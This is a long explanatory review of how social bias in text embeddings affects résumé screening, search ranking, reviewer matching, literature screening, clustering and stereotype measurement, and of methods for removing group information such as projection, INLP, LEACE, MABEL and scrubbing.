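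Giving every applicant the surname Williams keeps the comparison simple but makes some names unrealistic. "Mohammad Williams", for example, appears only three times in the 3.1 trillion tokens of the DOLMA text corpus. Wilson and Caliskan also counted Mohammad, Ahmad and Abdul as Black men's names, so part of the disadvantage for Black men could reflect how the models treat names associated with Islam. The experiment includes no Asian or Hispanic applicants.

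Employers also use other filters. Software may require a licence, search for keywords or reject people who live too far away before it compares embeddings, and a slower model may reorder the results afterwards. These steps could shrink the effect of a name by leaving few applicants with similar scores, or they could add other biases. A small change in rank may not matter if a recruiter reads all 30 résumés for a job, but it could determine whether the recruiter sees an applicant's résumé if there are 3,000 and the recruiter reads only the first 50.

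Finally, a person usually makes the decision, but that may offer less protection than it seems. In a later experiment that Wilson worked on, described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 528 people screened applicants using AI recommendations. Each saw two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equal qualifications, plus a less qualified fifth candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that participants followed moderately biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. The recommendations were simulated and the participants were recruited online, so professional recruiters filling a real vacancy might be more careful. They would also have to notice the bias, which is difficult for anyone who sees only the shortlist and not the same résumés under other names.

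## What inherited bias does to research that searches, sorts or measures texts about people

Researchers use embeddings to find documents, choose reviewers, sort interview answers and measure stereotypes. Bias in any of these uses can change what they conclude about a group of people, even when there are no applicants to judge. The evidence is much better for search than for the other uses.

### Search results for gender-neutral questions

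If a search system's encoder associates a topic with men, the system could show readers a passage about a man before an equally useful one about a woman. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, looked for this bias using MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with questions that people had typed into Bing.

The study compared the word-matching method BM25 with six neural rankers that reordered its results. Four of the rankers used GloVe vectors and two were fine-tuned versions of BERT. The BERT rankers read the question and the passage together, so they are more like the slower models that search systems use as a second step than like sentence-embedding models.

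For each of the seven systems, Rekabsaz and Schedl took the 500 questions whose top results leaned most towards men and the 500 whose top results leaned most towards women. That gave 3,924 different questions. Crowd workers then identified 1,765 with no reference to gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect".

In the simpler of their two ways of scoring a passage, it gets one male point if it contains any of 32 male words, such as "he", and one female point if it contains any of 32 female words. The bias of the top t results is:

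bias = (1/t) Σ [male(dᵢ) − female(dᵢ)]

Here dᵢ is the passage in position i. If four of the top ten passages contain a male word and three contain a female word, the bias is 0.1.

All seven systems returned results biased towards men. For the top ten results, the average bias was 0.039 with BM25, 0.052 with the larger BERT and 0.056 with the smaller one. Across all measures and cut-offs, the neural rankers were more biased towards men than BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons. The difference in a single search is small, though. The increase from 0.039 to 0.056 adds 0.17 to the male surplus in ten results, or about one passage in every six searches.

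Rekabsaz and Schedl also trained the four GloVe rankers starting from random vectors, which is the closest they came to isolating inherited bias. Pre-trained vectors increased the male lean or left it unchanged in 53 of 64 comparisons. MatchPyramid's bias, for example, was 0.047 with GloVe vectors and 0.040 with random ones.

These figures don't show how skewed an ordinary search is, because Rekabsaz and Schedl chose questions for their skewed results. The neural rankers also supplied 12 of the 14 lists of questions, so the selection may have included more questions on which those rankers happened to be extreme. The score ignores relevance, so a ranker that found better answers could look more biased if those answers were about men.

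### Why later search studies disagree

A year later, Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, found the opposite order. They used 215 questions for which skewed results could reinforce inequality, such as "how important is a governor?", and measured neutrality instead of a lean towards men. A passage scores 1 if it has almost no gendered words or equal numbers for men and women, and 0 if all its gendered words refer to one gender. Passages ranked near the top count for more.

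BM25 scored 0.786, lower than every neural ranker, while two small BERT rankers scored about 0.85. BM25's top 200 passages would have scored 0.948 in random order. All the rankers therefore moved one-sided passages towards the top, but the neural rankers did so less than BM25.

Both results could be correct. Suppose one ranker returns three passages about men, three about women and four about neither. Its lean towards men is zero, but only 40% of its results are neutral. If another ranker returns one passage about a man and nine neutral ones, its lean is 0.1 and 90% of its results are neutral. The second list is better by the new measure but worse by the old one.

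Counting gendered words also misclassifies some passages. Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, give the example of a nine-year-old boy at a clinic with "his mother", who struggles with "her" son's hair. The passage is about a boy, but its male and female words balance, so the count treats it as neutral. When people labelled 893 passages as male, female or neutral, the word count matched their judgment of whether a passage was neutral in 78% of cases. Calling every passage neutral would have matched in 71%.

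Mousavian and colleagues used the human labels to compare how much exposure each ranker gave to male and female passages. In their sample of 20 of the 1,765 original questions, BERT had a smaller gap than BM25.

| Study | Questions | What the score measures | BM25 | BERT ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rekabsaz and Schedl | 1,765 | Lean towards men (0 is even) | 0.039 | 0.052 to 0.056 |
| Rekabsaz and colleagues | 215 | Neutrality (1 is best) | 0.786 | 0.852 to 0.854 |
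| Mousavian and colleagues | 20 | Gap in exposure, in either direction (0 is even) | 0.035 | 0.009 |

Twenty questions are too few to overturn the original result, but the claim that neural search is generally more biased than word matching now looks doubtful. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae and colleagues, 2025) adds to the doubt. On the 1,765 questions, four older neural rankers had a bias of 0.051 to 0.064 in their top ten results, compared with 0.048 for BM25, a word-matching method. A newer neural ranker scored 0.047 and was much better than BM25 at finding relevant passages.

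The best evidence about sentence-embedding models comes from Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*. They tested five on *Grep-BiasIR* (2022), a set of 118 gender-neutral queries and 708 documents. Each document comes in three versions that differ only in gendered words. For the query "career opportunities nurse", the three versions of one document explain why nursing is a great career for women, for men and for "you".

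Many documents scored about the same in their male, female and neutral versions. Where the scores differed, the male version tended to score higher than the female one in all five models, and the neutral version tended to score highest. Since nothing else in the documents changed, the encoder must have caused the differences. Some of the neutral version's advantage is harmless, because a document that says "partner" repeats a word from the query "when is a partner too tall?". This overlap can't explain why male versions scored higher than female ones, since the queries mention neither gender.

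Chen and colleagues measured the encoder's effect on scores, but not how often that effect would change which documents a researcher reads. If a language model writes its answers from the retrieved documents, the skew could affect those answers too.

### Matching papers to reviewers and questions to experts

Large conferences use software to help decide who reviews each paper. As *PeerReview4All* (2018) describes, the software first computes a similarity score for every pair of paper and reviewer, which estimates how competent the reviewer is to judge that paper. It then assigns reviewers, limiting how many papers each person gets.

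The paper's own method makes the assignment fair by maximizing the total similarity between the worst-served submission and its reviewers. This protects submissions on unusual subjects, but it takes the similarity scores as given. If two reviewers know a subject equally well but score 0.84 and 0.81 because of how they write, the method treats the lower-scoring one as less competent.

No one appears to have tested whether reviewers' names, institutions or non-native English shift these scores. Names and institutions can't affect the embedding if the software encodes only titles and abstracts. Non-native English is a more plausible problem because the wording of every abstract is encoded.

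Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* They used SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, to encode the titles and abstracts of 5.65 million papers with authors in non-English-speaking countries, and computed each paper's average cosine similarity to American papers from the same field and year. After the release of ChatGPT, papers with signs of AI-assisted writing moved closer to the American ones than other papers from the same countries did. The effect was strongest for teams from countries whose languages differ most from English.

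This suggests that writing style affects similarity between papers on comparable subjects. But the papers are only loosely matched by subject. Similarity in the life sciences fell in 2023, which Filimonovic and colleagues think happened because research on Covid-19 declined. Authors who use AI may also choose different topics from those who don't. SciBERT had no contrastive fine-tuning, and a model trained to match papers by subject might respond less to style.

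The best evidence on expert finding concerns a step before any text comparison. In *Understanding and Addressing Gender Bias in Expert Finding Task*, Amendola, Passarella and colleagues (2024) studied systems that suggest who could answer a question on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. From 2017 to 2022, women were 9.7% of the people who answered questions and wrote 8.6% of the accepted answers, based on genders that software inferred from names and countries.

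Many systems that recommend experts on question-and-answer sites consider only the most active users, or those with enough accepted answers. Amendola and colleagues found that this favours men, who are more active on the site they studied but not necessarily more competent. Changing this rule brought women's share of the recommended experts closer to their share of users, without making the system less accurate.

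The data used after that step also affects who is selected. Models that use only the text of questions and answers may select more men, while models that use only social connections may over-represent women, who tend to interact with each other. This supports the view that selection rules can matter more than the encoder, though Amendola and colleagues didn't compare encoders.

Results from chat models are more reassuring. *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (2024) found that the gender, race and nationality of the authors whom chat models recommended didn't differ significantly from the actual mix of authors. Most of those authors are men, so the recommendations reproduced an existing imbalance without making it detectably worse. These results are less relevant to embedding models because the chat models generated their recommendations instead of ranking papers by cosine similarity.

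### Screening studies for a review

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study on a question and combine the results. A search can return thousands of abstracts, so a team might rank them by similarity to a description of the topic, or to studies it already knows are relevant, and stop reading at some point down the list. The embedding then affects which studies count as evidence.

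Some studies are already missing before this step. *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (2023) cites work showing that a major citation index left out most non-English journals.

Among the remaining studies, similarity scores may not reflect what the reviewers care about. *Specialized Document Embeddings for Aspect-based Similarity of Research Papers* (2022) found signs that general-purpose paper embeddings reflect the dataset a paper uses more than its method. A team using them to find every study with a certain method could therefore rank some of those studies too low. Studies of poorer populations could also rank lower if the encoder favours datasets from wealthy countries because it was trained on more papers about them. This is a guess, since the 2022 paper measured aspects of research and not countries or social groups.

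An invented example shows what a small skew could do. Suppose 200 relevant studies exist, half by teams in English-speaking countries and half by teams elsewhere. Within each group, similarity scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. The average score is 0.82 for the English-speaking countries and 0.81 for the others, and writing style alone causes the difference. The treatment under review has an average effect of 0.40 in the English-speaking countries and 0.20 elsewhere, so the correct overall average is 0.30.

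| Lowest score the team reads | Studies from English-speaking countries | Studies from elsewhere | Share from elsewhere | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 75 | 63 | 46% | 0.31 |
| 0.86 | 9 | 5 | 36% | 0.33 |

With the lower cut-off, the team misses 25 studies from English-speaking countries and 37 from elsewhere, but the average effect hardly changes. With the higher cut-off, the estimate is 10% too high, although losing 186 of the 200 studies would be a much bigger problem. The skew would matter more in a review of how well the treatment works outside English-speaking countries.

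A team can check for this with little effort by reading a random sample of abstracts from below the cut-off, counting the relevant studies the ranking missed and noting where they came from.

### Grouping interviews, survey answers and clinical notes

Researchers with thousands of open-ended answers may encode them as embeddings and use software to group similar ones. Each group becomes a theme, such as "cost" or "waiting times". Alternatively, a researcher labels some answers by hand, and a classifier trained on their embeddings labels the rest. Both methods use the embeddings to determine which answers count as expressing the same idea.

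Results could be skewed if the embeddings of answers from one social group lie close together for reasons other than their content. For example, patients who describe the same pain in two dialects might be sorted under separate themes. This can happen only if the embeddings contain information about the group, which they often do. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) trained simple classifiers to recover identity groups from the embeddings of many language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery, the scores ranged from 0.97 to 1 on biographies, where pronouns reveal gender, and from 0.08 to 0.31 on one collection of hateful posts.

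How well embeddings of tweets revealed African American English varied by encoder. Four families of models scored above 0.9, while OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models did no better than random guessing. The choice of encoder could therefore affect whether dialect influences the themes.

Themes may not divide texts by social group, even when a classifier can identify the group perfectly. K-means, a common clustering method, searches for clusters that minimise the average squared distance from each text to the centre of its cluster. If the centres of two equally large sets of texts are a distance D apart, separating the sets reduces that average by D²/4. Suppose answers about cost and answers about waiting times are 0.4 apart, while men's and women's answers are 0.1 apart in another direction. Splitting by subject reduces the average by 0.04, while splitting by gender reduces it by only 0.0025,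 so k-means splits by subject. But if every answer is about cost, gender could be the largest remaining difference.

Gray and Wu extended WEAT in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models* (2025). The original test compares two groups at a time, which is awkward for attributes that usually have more than two, such as race, age or region. Their version, SD-WEAT, computes effect sizes for many arrangements of the test and uses their standard deviation as the bias score.

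The spread of effect sizes can show differences that their average doesn't. Suppose one encoder gives effect sizes of 0.9, −0.7, 0.1 and −0.3, and another gives 0.1, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.05. Both average zero, but their standard deviations are 0.68 and 0.09. But a standard deviation is never negative, so it can't show which group has the worse associations. A hospital would have to look at the separate effect sizes to find out.

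Like WEAT, SD-WEAT is an intrinsic measure, so a high score doesn't show that software will put a Black patient's notes under the wrong theme. Neither Gray and Wu's measure nor Schröder and colleagues' classifiers test whether the final themes differ unfairly between groups, so this harm is plausible but unmeasured for interviews, surveys and clinical notes. Researchers could measure it by hand-coding a sample from each group and comparing the software's error rates between groups.

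### Measuring a society's stereotypes

Some researchers set out to study the stereotypes in embeddings. In 2018, Nikhil Garg and colleagues used word embeddings trained on texts from different decades to trace a century of gender and ethnic stereotypes in the United States. In 2019, Austin Kozlowski and colleagues described a similar approach in *The Geometry of Culture*. They subtracted the vectors of words such as "poor" from those of words such as "rich" to get a direction for wealth, then measured where other words fell along it.

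Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, used this method to test whether English associates abstract ideas with men. They compared people's ratings of about 100,000 words and phrases, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), with the terms' gender associations in 12 language models. The tenth of terms with the most feminine associations averaged 3.42, and the tenth with the most masculine associations averaged 2.83.

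The direction was the same in all 12 models, but the average correlation was only −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings. The correlation ranged from −0.07 to −0.23 across models, so a researcher using only one model could have found an effect three times as large as a researcher using another. Guilbeault and Desikan also checked the pattern in 11 million online images and in people's free associations, which makes it much less likely that the embeddings created it.

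*Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024) found similar variation among nine embedding models. The models generally associated caring jobs with women and leadership with men, but their associations for other jobs differed, and small changes in wording could change the results. A stereotype that appears in only one encoder may therefore reflect that encoder more than the culture.

The problem is worse when researchers want to study a particular set of texts, such as one newspaper's archive. If they train word vectors on the archive alone, any stereotype in the vectors comes from the archive. But small archives don't contain enough text for this, and a pre-trained encoder brings stereotypes from its own training text. In a simple model, the association that researchers measure is:

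measured = a + b · true

The measured association is a + b × the true association, where a is the encoder's own stereotype and b is the share of the archive's stereotype that the measurement captures. Suppose a is 0.15 and b is 0.5. A newspaper with a true association of 0.02 then has a measured association of 0.16, and one with 0.10 has 0.20. The first newspaper appears to have a strong stereotype when it has almost none, and the measured difference between the two newspapers is half the true difference.

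The newspapers are still in the right order because a is the same for both. The value of a might differ if one newspaper prints much shorter articles, since these give the encoder less context to override what it already learned. If a were 0.20 for the less stereotyped newspaper, that newspaper would measure 0.21 and appear to be the more stereotyped one.

Swapping the gendered words in every article and measuring again could help separate the archive's stereotype from the encoder's. The swap reverses the archive's stereotype but leaves the encoder's in place, so the less stereotyped newspaper in the example would score 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.14. The average of this and the original 0.16 is 0.15, which is the encoder's contribution. Swapped text can be unnatural, so the result would be approximate.

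### Race scales without a neutral middle

Researchers have also used embeddings to measure racism, as *The news in black and white* (2025) does for South African news. A common method averages the vectors of African names and of European names and subtracts one average from the other. A word's score on the resulting scale is:

score(x) = x · (average African name − average European name)

Positive scores are supposed to mean that a word is closer to Black people and negative scores that it is closer to White people. This assumes that zero is neutral. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) challenges this assumption because texts often treat White people as the norm and mention race only when someone isn't White. Words that have nothing to do with race could then lie closer to European names.

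Suppose neutral words such as "table" and "Tuesday" have an average dot product of 0.30 with European names and 0.22 with African names. The difference gives them a score of −0.08, on the White side of the scale. If "criminal" scores −0.03, a researcher might conclude that the news associates crime with White people. But "criminal" is 0.05 closer to the African side than neutral words are, which suggests the opposite. Researchers can correct for this by using the average score of a set of neutral words as the zero point. They also need to check that rare names aren't causing the shift, since word frequency distorts distances too.

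The choice of names also affects the scale. *Anchoring race* compared several sets of names and groups in vectors trained on Google News, South African news and Wikipedia. Sub-Saharan African and European names gave more stable scales than the alternatives and matched human ratings best, while American names worked less well outside their original setting. A close match with human ratings is useful for choosing names, but it doesn't show that zero is neutral, because adding 0.08 to every score would leave the correlation with the ratings unchanged.

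## Whether group information can be removed from embeddings

Researchers measure gender or race in embeddings by subtracting one group's average vector from another's. Developers can then delete the resulting direction from every vector so that software has less information to discriminate by. Deleting one direction is easy, but it may leave group information behind, because an encoder can store the same information in many directions and a résumé can reveal someone's gender without mentioning it.

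### Subtracting a gender direction

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and found the direction along which the pairs differ most. If g is that direction, scaled to length 1, projection removes the part of a word's vector w that lies along it:

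w′ = w − (w · g) g

Suppose each vector has two numbers, with "she" at (0.5, 0.6) and "he" at (−0.1, −0.2). The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and can serve as g. If "nurse" is at (0.7, 0.1), its dot product with g is 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) from "nurse" leaves (0.4, −0.3).

| Word | Vector | Dot product with g | Vector after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.5 | (0.40, −0.30) |
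| receptionist | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.3 | (0.32, −0.24) |
| engineer | (−0.5, 0.0) | −0.3 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| captain | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.2 | (−0.48, 0.36) |

Projection guarantees only that every vector in the last column has a dot product of zero with g, which makes each word exactly as similar to "she" as to "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues left words such as "grandmother" alone because gender is part of their meaning. Crowd workers judged 19% of the analogies from the original vectors to be stereotyped, compared with 6% after the repair. Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed.

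Sent-Debias, from *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020), extends this to sentences. It collects real sentences that contain a gendered word, swaps the word for its counterpart and encodes both versions. It treats the main directions in which the two versions differ as gender directions and subtracts them from every sentence vector. No dictionary lists which sentences are gendered by definition, so the method also removes gender from sentences that are about gender, which could worsen a search for clinical trials that enrolled only women.

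Projection also leaves part of a name's effect in place. Suppose replacing "John" with "Joan" shifts a résumé's vector in a direction whose cosine with g is 0.6. The shift keeps 80% of its length after projection, because √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. If a company later fine-tunes the encoder, projection may not change the final model's bias. Steed and colleagues found that Sent-Debias barely changed the bias of their fine-tuned occupation classifier.

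### Words that still cluster by gender

In the table, projection sets all four dot products to zero, but "nurse" and "receptionist" still point the same way and "engineer" and "captain" point the opposite way. Anyone who knew that "nurse" had leaned female could guess that "receptionist" had too.

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that this happens in real embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "she" in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most towards "he", leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then used k-means to sort the 1,000 words into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original lean 99.9% of the time with the original vectors, and still matched it 92.5% of the time after Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection.

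Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict whether 4,000 others had originally leaned male or female. Debiasing reduced its accuracy only from 98% to 89%. With another method, which confines gender to one number in the vector during training so that developers can drop it, the classifier was still 97% accurate.

One objection to projection is that the gender direction measures the bias but doesn't contain all of it. A method that deletes the direction will always pass a test based on that direction. This is a convincing objection to claims that projection removes gender bias, though the clusters of female-leaning words don't reflect stereotypes alone. "Nurse", "midwife" and "ward" lean female in ordinary text, but they are also all related to hospitals, so an encoder that no longer placed them together would lose accurate information about what they mean.

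### Removing everything a linear classifier can use

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which Gonen and Goldberg co-wrote, is one of the replies to their objection. It introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which uses labelled examples to learn which directions to remove, instead of choosing them in advance. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats this on what remains until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

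In the two-number example, a second round would find and delete the direction (0.8, −0.6), which still separates the jobs. All four words would then be at (0, 0), losing all their meaning along with gender. Real vectors have more numbers, so they can lose more directions before this happens. On GloVe vectors with 300 numbers, INLP took 35 rounds to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49%, and the k-means clusters no longer matched gender. But a small neural network, which can use curved boundaries, still reached 85%.

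On the Bias-in-Bios biographies, INLP roughly halved the gap between women's and men's true positive rates for an occupation classifier built on BERT vectors, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy from about 81% to 75%.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gets the linear guarantee in one step, with a formula. It relies on a mathematical result: a linear classifier can't achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the vectors if, and only if, the groups have the same average vector. So it is enough to make the averages equal. For two groups, the formula is:

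x′ = x − d · [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̄)] / [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d]

Here d is the difference between the two groups' average vectors, x̄ is the average of all the vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the vectors vary together. The fraction is a linear estimate of which group the text belongs to. If the groups are the same size, the fraction averages ½ for one and −½ for the other, so subtracting the fraction times d gives both groups the same average vector.

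Of all linear methods that provide this guarantee, LEACE changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. A company can apply it to stored vectors without retraining anything. It needs a sample of texts labelled by gender, and the guarantee holds only for texts like those in the sample.

LEACE doesn't prevent nonlinear models from recovering group information. Suppose one number in the vector is always close to 0 for women, while for men it is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to correct, but a rule that checks the distance from 0 can tell the men from the women. This matters much more to an employer who puts a neural network on top of the embeddings than to one who uses logistic regression. LEACE doesn't fully protect ranking by cosine either, because the cosine divides by the vector's length, which can still differ between groups.

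### Retraining on gender-swapped sentences

Developers can also retrain the encoder on examples that treat men and women alike. He, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *MABEL*, did this with the kind of sentence pairs that made SimCSE more stereotyped in Luo and Glass's tests. They took pairs in which the first sentence supports the second and at least one mentions gender, and made a copy of each with the gendered words swapped, so "girl" became "boy". Training then combined contrastive fine-tuning on all the pairs with a second quantity to minimize, the alignment loss:

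alignment loss = average of [cos(p̂, ĥ) − cos(p, h)]²

Here p and h are the vectors of the two sentences in a pair, and p̂ and ĥ are the vectors of their swapped copies. If "a man is treating a patient" and "a man is at work" have a cosine of 0.80 while the versions about a woman have 0.70, the pair adds 0.01 to the sum. Training reduces the loss by bringing the two cosines closer together. In an optional third part of the training, the model fills in blanked-out words, as in BERT's training, to preserve the information it holds about individual words.

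MABEL discourages differences in how well men and women fit the same context, without trying to make gender unreadable. Its contrastive loss even treats "a woman is at work" as a wrong match for "a man is treating a patient", which encourages separate embeddings for the two. Discouraging differences in fit is close to what a fair résumé ranking requires. Most job descriptions contain no gendered words, so swapping gendered words would leave them unchanged, and the alignment loss would be the squared difference between a man's cosine similarity with the job and a woman's.

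None of this is guaranteed to hold for new text. The alignment loss had a default weight of only 0.05, against 0.95 for the contrastive loss, and many of the training sentences describe photographs and so have little in common with the sentences in résumés. The swaps also came from a fixed list of word pairs, which can't cover the thousands of first names that applicants have.

Jacqueline He and colleagues report that MABEL was fairer than earlier general-purpose methods on their tests and kept its performance on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. Training it took about 134,000 sentences, while an older method was retrained for a million steps on Wikipedia text with gendered words swapped. They also found that many methods that score well on SEAT, the association test for sentences, don't show the same gains on other tests. SEAT scores had been the evidence that several of those methods,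 including Sent-Debias, worked.

### Deleting the cues and training against a gender classifier

An employer who can't change the encoder can edit the text before encoding it (called scrubbing) or make the scoring model ignore gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared the two methods, separately and together, with nine encoders.

Their synthetic CVs come from the FairCVdb dataset. Each has a short biography and structured fields for qualities such as education, experience and languages. Each CV also has a fair score and a gender-biased version of that score. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained their models on the biased scores, since real employers rarely have fair ones, and kept the fair scores to check the results.

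Scrubbing names, pronouns and titles cut the accuracy of the gender classifiers from at least 96.9% to between 74.5% and 80.2%. Which gender was misclassified more often depended on the embedding. After scrubbing, the classifier using fastText correctly classified 80% of the men and 69% of the women, while the one using GloVe correctly classified 73% of the men and 79% of the women. The classifiers took the structured fields as input as well as the biographies, so the embeddings may not account for all of this accuracy.

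For the second approach they used adversarial training with gradient reversal. A neural network combines the biography's embedding with the structured fields and passes them through shared layers, which produce an internal vector. From this vector, one part of the network predicts the hiring score and another predicts gender. Training normally adjusts every weight to reduce the errors of whatever depends on it. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the gender part's signal before it reaches the shared layers:

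change in shared weights ∝ −(∂L_score/∂θ − λ · ∂L_gender/∂θ)

L_score and L_gender are the errors of the two predictions, θ is the set of shared weights, and λ sets how strongly training counters gender prediction. Training improves the gender part's predictions while adjusting the shared layers to make gender harder to predict.

Suppose that slightly raising a shared weight would reduce the score error at a rate of 0.2 and the gender error at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary training would raise the weight. With reversal, the net benefit of raising it is 0.2 − 0.5λ, so training still raises the weight if λ is 0.1 but lowers it if λ is 1. Reversal can therefore lower a weight even when raising it would improve score prediction, because raising it would also improve gender prediction.

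### Who made the shortlist

Each model ranked the 4,800 CVs set aside for testing. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared its top 100 with the top 100 by the fair scores. The published rates correspond to 49 men and 51 women in the fair top 100, which gives these counts for all-MiniLM-L6-v2:

| Method | Best-qualified men found (of 49) | Best-qualified women found (of 51) | Women on the shortlist of 100 |
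|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 45 (92%) | 20 (39%) | 24 |
| Adversarial training | 42 (86%) | 28 (55%) | 38 |
| Scrubbing | 41 (84%) | 32 (63%) | 40 |
| Scrubbing and adversarial training | 41 (84%) | 36 (71%) | 47 |

The published figure is only a ratio, so the last column assumes that women were the smaller group on each shortlist. With the original text, 31 of the 76 men on the shortlist didn't belong in the top 100. With the scrubbed text, the shortlist included 12 more of the best women and four fewer of the best men.

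The other encoders mostly showed the same pattern. With the original text and no adversarial training, the models found 35% to 47% of the best women, compared with 49% to 69% after adversarial training and 61% to 71% after scrubbing. Scrubbing left a smaller gap between men and women than adversarial training did for eight of the nine encoders. That is a strong result for the simpler method, especially because Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys let the adversarial models, which were trained on the original text, deviate further from the biased scores to improve fairness.

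Adding adversarial training to scrubbing is harder to recommend. It narrowed the gap for five encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and widened it for four. With text-embedding-3-small, the gap grew from 9 to 25 percentage points. Some of these differences could be chance, because a different result for one woman changes the women's rate by two percentage points and each final model was evaluated only once on the test CVs.

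GloVe with the original text matched the biased scores more closely than any other combination of encoder and text, but it found only 18 of the 51 best women. After scrubbing, the three encoders with the widest gaps were among the four that revealed gender least. For an employer choosing a method, the accuracy of a gender classifier is therefore a poor substitute for checking the shortlist.

It is also unclear how much gender information adversarial training removed, because Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys didn't train a new gender classifier on their adversarial models' internal vectors. Adversarial training adjusts the shared layers to make one particular gender predictor fail, but a new predictor might still work. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg found that new classifiers recovered information that the original adversary could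 no longer use.

### What synthetic CVs leave out

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys caution that real CVs are messier than those in FairCVdb and reveal gender in more varied and less predictable ways. FairCVdb is also balanced by gender, ethnicity and occupational sector. In a real pool, where most applicants for some jobs are women and most for others are men, career history alone would be a strong clue to gender, so scrubbing would hide less.

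The dataset also makes removal appear to do little harm to candidate selection. Peña and colleagues, who created it, computed the fair scores from the structured fields, so a model can find the best candidates even if it learns nothing from the biography. Every encoder found more of the best candidates overall after scrubbing than before. In a real application, much of the relevant evidence is in the text, mixed with the cues that reveal gender, so removing those cues may also damage the evidence. The experiment couldn't detect that damage.

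As in Isley and colleagues' experiment, a formula added the bias to the scores. Human reviewers are unfair in less regular ways, so the best remedy for the formula's bias may not be the best for theirs.

### Gender cues in résumés written by AI

More applicants now use chat models to write their résumés, which can restore the cues that scrubbing is meant to remove. *Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* on 16 November 2026, measured this with six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It grew out of a Bocconi University project that Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) presented as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*.

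The researchers had the models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, 60 for each model and occupation, varying only the applicant's gender in the prompt. After they removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the gender given in the prompt 81% of the time, according to Antipov (2026) in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a Russian news report on the paper. The women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion.

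This accuracy is close to what Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found after scrubbing, but it measures something different because the chat models had the applicant's gender and added the cues themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) rightly notes that the figure doesn't show how often an employer could identify a real applicant's gender. The figure is still evidence that wording alone can carry a strong gender signal, even when the applicants' records are identical.

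The models also scored the résumés. In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's, and their chance of passing a simulated first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. In occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, women's scores were higher by about the same amount. Antipov reports two causes. The models scored the same document differently when only the stated gender changed, and their scores also depended on the wording they had generated for each gender. Scrubbing would remove the effect of the stated gender but not that of the wording.

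More detailed information about education and experience made the men's and women's résumés more alike but didn't remove the bias in scoring. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions.

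Across all occupations, the advantages and disadvantages nearly cancelled out. In those reactions, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that an audit based on averages would approve a system that is unfair in particular occupations, so auditors should check each occupation separately. The same applies to tests of removal methods. Removing a single gender direction relies on "female" having the same effect in every occupation, but here it lowered scores in some and raised them in others.

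The experiment used chat models to score the résumés, so it doesn't show that an embedding model would rank them the same way. It also covered only English résumés and American occupations, and no real employer made a decision.

### Whether removal is the right aim

If these methods worked perfectly, nobody could predict gender from an embedding, but the embedding would also have to leave out every fact that is more common in one gender. Nearly all midwives are women, so a vector that includes midwifery experience also reveals something about gender. A maternity hospital couldn't search for midwives using vectors that leave out midwifery experience.

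LEACE preserves as much of an embedding as it can, but it still alters relevant information. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for years of programming experience and one for a writing style irrelevant to the job. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, the men average (3, 1) and the women (1, −1). Within each gender, the two numbers vary independently and by the same amount. LEACE moves both averages to (2, 0).

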